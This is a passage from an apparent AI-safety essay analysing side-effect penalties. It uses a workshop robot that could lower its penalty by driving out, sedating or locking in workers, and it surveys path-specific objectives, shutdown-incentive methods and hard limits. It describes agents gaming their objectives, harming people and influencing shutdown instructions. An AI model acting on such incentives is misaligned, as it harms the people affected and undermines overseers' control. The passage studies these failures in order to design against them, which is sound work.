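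Some affected agents may be programs, which are easy to copy. Suppose a listed program runs as two copies, one losing 8 points and the other none. If the list has a single entry for both, the robot can lower its penalty by making sure the software finds the unharmed copy. Giving each copy its own entry prevents this, but the robot then has a reason to stop programs from being copied, just as it had to keep out the new worker.

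A person can also stay on the list but lose the penalty's protection. If the software measures a worker's loss by how much the noise disturbs him, it counts no loss for a sedated worker, even though he is in view and correctly identified. It is safer to measure what people are still able to do, as Heitzig and Potham's objective does.

### A count the robot cannot influence

Several of these repairs need records that the robot cannot change. The company's staff office could keep the list, add people when it hires them and let workers report their own departures. The robot would then gain nothing by deleting names, reclassifying people or turning its own camera away, as long as nobody chooses the office's methods based on how well the robot scores.

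An outside count does not stop the robot from driving people out, so the default loss still has to deter that. The office may also rely on evidence the robot can falsify or on people the robot can mislead.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) discusses two proposals that separate the agent's actions from its reward more strictly. In decoupled approval, the agent receives feedback on a different action from the one it took. Counterfactual reward functions depend on what would have happened under a default policy. If the second idea were applied to the list, the names would again come from the inaction baseline, which would still require a simulation.

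### Objectives that ignore membership

Farquhar and colleagues' own method leaves certain effects out of the agent's objective altogether. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs might be an example. To remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate part, the method cuts the causal path that runs through it from action to reward:

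1. The designer chooses a default action.
2. The software predicts how the delicate part would develop if the agent took the default action.
3. It predicts everything else from the action the agent is considering, with the delicate part held to that first prediction.
4. It calculates the reward from the combined result.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person next to a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent judges the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

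In the workshop, choosing which agents to count could be the delicate part. In the earlier example, the task is worth 10 points and the detour loses the robot 6. A second, quicker detour would lose it only 5 and disturb nobody with noise, but would trip a lock that permanently shuts one worker out. The totals below are calculated from the rules, not measured in an experiment.

| Plan | Current set | Membership ignored | Fixed list |
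|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, everyone present | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Short route, all three removed | 7 | −5 | −23 |
| Original detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Quicker detour that locks a worker out | 5 | 5 | −5 |

If the penalty tracks the current set of workers, the robot removes everyone. If the objective ignores membership, the robot gains nothing by removing workers, because the software calculates all three workers' losses as if they were still present. But the robot then has no reason to avoid locking a worker out, so it takes the quicker detour. It takes the original detour only with the fixed list.

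Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a system to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet. A workforce is not stable in this sense if ordinary noise makes people quit.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news recommender. It slowed the change in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy, although even random recommendations changed those interests somewhat. They did not treat readers' loyalty as delicate, because a good service may fairly earn it. The mix of visitors shifted about as fast as before, so the experiment does not test an objective that ignores which readers remain. The method also needs a simulation or further assumptions,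 because experiments alone cannot identify these effects over several steps.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) later used a broader definition of an incentive to influence people, which includes accidental side effects, and did not assume that these are mostly harmless.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a similar gap in methods for shutting down AI systems. One method gives the agent a compensating reward when a human tells it to shut down, so the agent has no incentive to influence the instruction, but it also has no incentive to preserve equipment that only matters during shutdown. A later version fixes some of these problems but does not give the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt therefore define the behaviour they want directly. The agent must obey, must ensure that the human asks for shutdown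 when it is needed, and must be safe to shut down at any time.

A designer could similarly combine an objective that ignores membership with a separate penalty for each exit the robot causes. In the table, any such penalty above 1 point would make the robot choose the original detour. The penalty could be as low as the harm of leaving itself, and would not have to exceed the largest loss a worker could suffer, because removing a worker would no longer cancel his other losses. A lower penalty would also weaken the robot's incentive to lock people in.

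### Hard limits on exits

A large enough task reward can still outweigh any penalty of this kind, whereas a hard constraint rules out certain plans whatever their reward. Krakovna and colleagues argue that hard constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general rule against side effects. For example, requiring that the starting state stay reachable would forbid making an omelette. Driving people out is specific enough for a designer to forbid with a hard constraint.

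*Outcome-Aware Agents* describes one way to apply a limit. Its planner simulates each possible action, discards those whose predicted results break a safety condition, and defers if none remain. In the workshop, the condition could be that nobody leaves who would otherwise have stayed.

Almost every action has some small chance of driving someone out, so a limit of zero risk would stop the robot from working. But a small allowance for each action can add up, so the limit has to cover the whole task. If each of 1,000 trips has a 0.1 per cent chance of driving someone out, the chance of driving out at least one person is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

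The robot can also use an allowance where it gains most. If it is allowed to cause one exit from the set, and the penalty counts only agents currently in the set, it will remove the worst-hit worker, because doing so scores 5 and the detour scores 4. A limit works better alongside a fixed list, because the list removes this gain. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers guarantees, but even these permit some violations, which are easier to accept when they involve noise than when they involve deaths.

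The designer must also decide which exits count as the robot's doing. Under the formal account in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its utility. A limit on intended exits would forbid the robot from clearing the room to lower its penalty. But it would allow the quicker detour, because the robot gains nothing from the locked-out worker's absence. A limit on every exit the robot causes would cover both cases, but the software would again have to determine who would have left anyway.

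Once the robot has used up its allowance, it may gain by locking the doors before anyone else can quit. The designer therefore needs a second limit that forbids the robot from stopping people who want to leave. Doors that always open from the inside, with locks the robot cannot control, would prevent simple confinement without anyone having to predict who would have stayed.
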